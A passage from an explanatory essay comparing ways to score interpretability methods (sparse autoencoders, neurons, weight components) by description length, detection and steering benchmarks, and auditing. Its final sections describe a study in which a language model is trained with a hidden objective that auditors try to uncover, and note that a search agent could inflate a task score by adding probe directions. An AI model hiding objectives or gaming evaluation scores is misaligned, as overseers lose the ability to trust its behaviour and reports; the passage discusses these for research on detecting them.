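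Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) proposed judging SAEs in this way in *Interpretability as Compression*. They argued that rewarding only reconstruction and sparsity leads to extremely wide dictionaries with very few active latents. When they trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits, the shortest descriptions used latents for line segments rather than for whole memorised digits or tiny fragments.

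Description length also penalizes needless splitting, which L0 alone can miss. If an SAE splits every latent into two narrower ones and L0 stays the same, identifying each active latent takes about one more bit, and the list of parts doubles in length.

A search could not improve this score by splitting each neuron into its two poles. Naming $k$ neurons and a sign for each takes $\log_2\binom{M}{k} + k$ bits, and so does naming $k$ poles with at most one from each neuron.

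The high L0 of neurons is less of a disadvantage when the score counts bits instead of active components. Specifying which 320 of 4,096 neurons are active, and how strongly, takes about 2,900 bits per token. Doing the same for an SAE with 64 of 65,536 latents active takes about 980. The neurons have five times the L0 but need only about three times as many bits.

### How the code can favour a unit

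These figures ignore reconstruction error, which could reverse the ranking. Suppose the 320 neurons leave 1% of the variance unexplained and the SAE leaves 15%. If the layer has 2,048 coordinates and the SAE's errors are bell-shaped and equally large in every coordinate, reducing them to 1% takes at least

$$2048 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{0.15}{0.01} \approx 4{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

per token. The SAE would then need about 5,000 bits and lose to the neurons. If the search tolerated 15% error, or cared only about errors that affected the output, the SAE could win. The person who sets the tolerance may therefore decide which unit the search finds.

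The method for naming active parts can also favour a unit. For the two dictionaries in section 2's dog example, the table below gives the average number of bits needed to state which latents are active, but not how strongly. Each figure assumes the most efficient code of its kind.

| Code | One latent per concept | "Dog" absorbs "animal" |
|---|---|---|
| Each latent coded separately | 1.35 | 1.19 |
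| Both latents coded together | 1.16 | 1.16 |

Only the first code rewards absorption. However, it treats latents separately, which is an advantage if, as Ayonrinde and colleagues argue, people should be able to understand each latent without knowing which others are active. They also suggest that description length naturally leads to hierarchical SAEs, where the code would state "animal" first and specify "dog" only if there is an animal.

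Using a more powerful code is not a general solution, because it might produce a much shorter message with no parts that anyone could study. A search that allowed every code would select for compression, so it has to restrict the code, and the restriction determines which units have short descriptions. The formula above describes directions briefly because it lists each part as a row of numbers and adds the active ones together. A polytope would need a list of boundaries and a different way to recover the activation.

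Weight components raise a further problem because their description length depends on what the receiver already knows. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to weights in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, which introduced APD. They looked for the shortest description of the mechanisms a network uses on each input. By the same formula, it takes roughly 1,440 bits to name the 205 subcomponents, out of about 10,000, that VPD needs on an average token. This covers all four layers of the small language model and doesn't need to include strengths, because the subcomponents compute them from the text.

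But a receiver can use the SAE's message to rebuild activations without the text, while VPD's message is useful only to a receiver who has the text. If both receivers had the text, the SAE's receiver could run the encoder and would need no message about which latents were active. The bits per input are best understood as the length of the explanation a person has to read. A fair comparison would fix the behaviour to explain, the accuracy required and what the reader knows, then compare the explanations' lengths.

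### Practical tasks with simple competitors

A task score measures how well any method solves a practical problem, such as detecting harmful requests, so it does not require a definition of a unit. It can also be applied to methods that do not decompose the network, and these have often scored higher than decomposition methods.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested detection in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, the study behind the 113 datasets in sae-probes. They compared classifiers trained on SAE latents with ordinary ones, such as logistic regression, trained directly on a model's activations. They expected latents to help most in difficult conditions, so they tested scarce data, very unequal classes, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data. For each dataset, they picked the best classifier on validation data, first from the ordinary ones alone and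 then with the SAE classifiers added. SAE classifiers did better on some datasets, but adding them did not consistently improve the results.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found something similar in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) when they tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. A linear probe was nearly perfect. A single SAE latent could not fit the training data, and about 20 latents could fit it but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new kinds of prompt. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

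Probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on the new prompts than probes trained on the original activations. The SAE had therefore lost relevant information that a more careful choice of latents would not have recovered. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes this kind of failure on useful work as one reason researchers stopped hoping for a single technique that would do everything.

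SAEs did even worse at steering, which means changing what a model writes. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues tested steering and detection on two Gemma-2 models, using 500 concepts taken from descriptions of SAE latents. For detection, the score is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. For steering, a language model rated how well the output expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The combined score runs from 0 to 2.

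| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained direction | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE latent chosen using labels | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |

On detection, choosing the latent with labels nearly closed the gap, so the dictionary often contained a suitable latent whose description was misleading. Choosing latents with labels did not help with steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that this is because the latents that best detect a concept in the input are rarely the ones that best produce it in the output. When they excluded latents with little effect on the output, SAE steering became two to three times better and competitive with supervised methods. Part of the original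 failure therefore came from how the latents were chosen, and a search that scored only one way of choosing them could have discarded a useful dictionary.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) ran similar tests on neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They selected neurons by the texts that made them fire, their descriptions and what they added to the output. Without any labelled examples, the neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, though usually worse than trained classifiers. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. That is a strong result, but it doesn't show how neurons compare with prompting, which did far better than every other method in AxBench.

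A search that rewarded only performance on these tasks could select a linear probe or a well-written prompt. A probe finds one direction for one concept that somebody has already labelled and leaves the rest of the network unexplained. A prompt does not describe the network's internal parts. The score would correctly identify which method to use for the task, but it would no longer guide a search for decompositions.

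The search could also require every candidate to reproduce the network's activations or output, and use probes and prompts only for comparison. An agent could still train a probe for each known task and add the probes' directions to an ordinary dictionary. This would raise the task score without improving the rest of the dictionary. Choosing the tasks after the agent submits its decomposition would prevent this, because the agent would not know which probes to add.

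### Concepts that nobody knows to look for

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) responded to the negative results. They argued that a dictionary's advantage should appear when people do not know what they are looking for, because it needs neither the labelled examples that a probe requires nor the named concept that a prompt requires. They think this explains why SAEs had done worse than other methods at detection and steering but had done well in exploratory work.

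The best example is a method called HypotheSAEs, from *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025). It looks for features of a text that predict some outcome, such as how many people click on a headline:

1. It trains an SAE on embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts.
2. It picks the latents that best predict the outcome.
3. A language model describes each one as a hypothesis that people can test.

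On real datasets, the dictionary-based method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as the alternatives, and it used one to two orders of magnitude less computation than recent methods based on language models. However, the findings are about headlines and speeches, so they do not show that the latents describe how a network computes its answers.

Auditing comes closer to that. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, using methods that included SAEs, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and it failed. A search could use audits like this to score methods, because the experimenter knows the objective and can check the auditor's answer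 against it.

It would also work with units other than latents. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had hidden. They used neurons in the same way to study models that had supposedly unlearned dangerous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Weight components might also suit such comparisons, since fine-tuning changes the weights directly.

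The teams' success with training data shows that an audit can succeed without decomposition. A search could run the same auditing agent once with each candidate's parts and once without any parts, then score each candidate by how many more hidden behaviours the agent found with its parts. The search would have to withhold the training data and limit how many questions the agent could ask the model. Otherwise the agent might find most of the behaviours without looking at the parts, and the score would barely distinguish neurons from latents or weight components.
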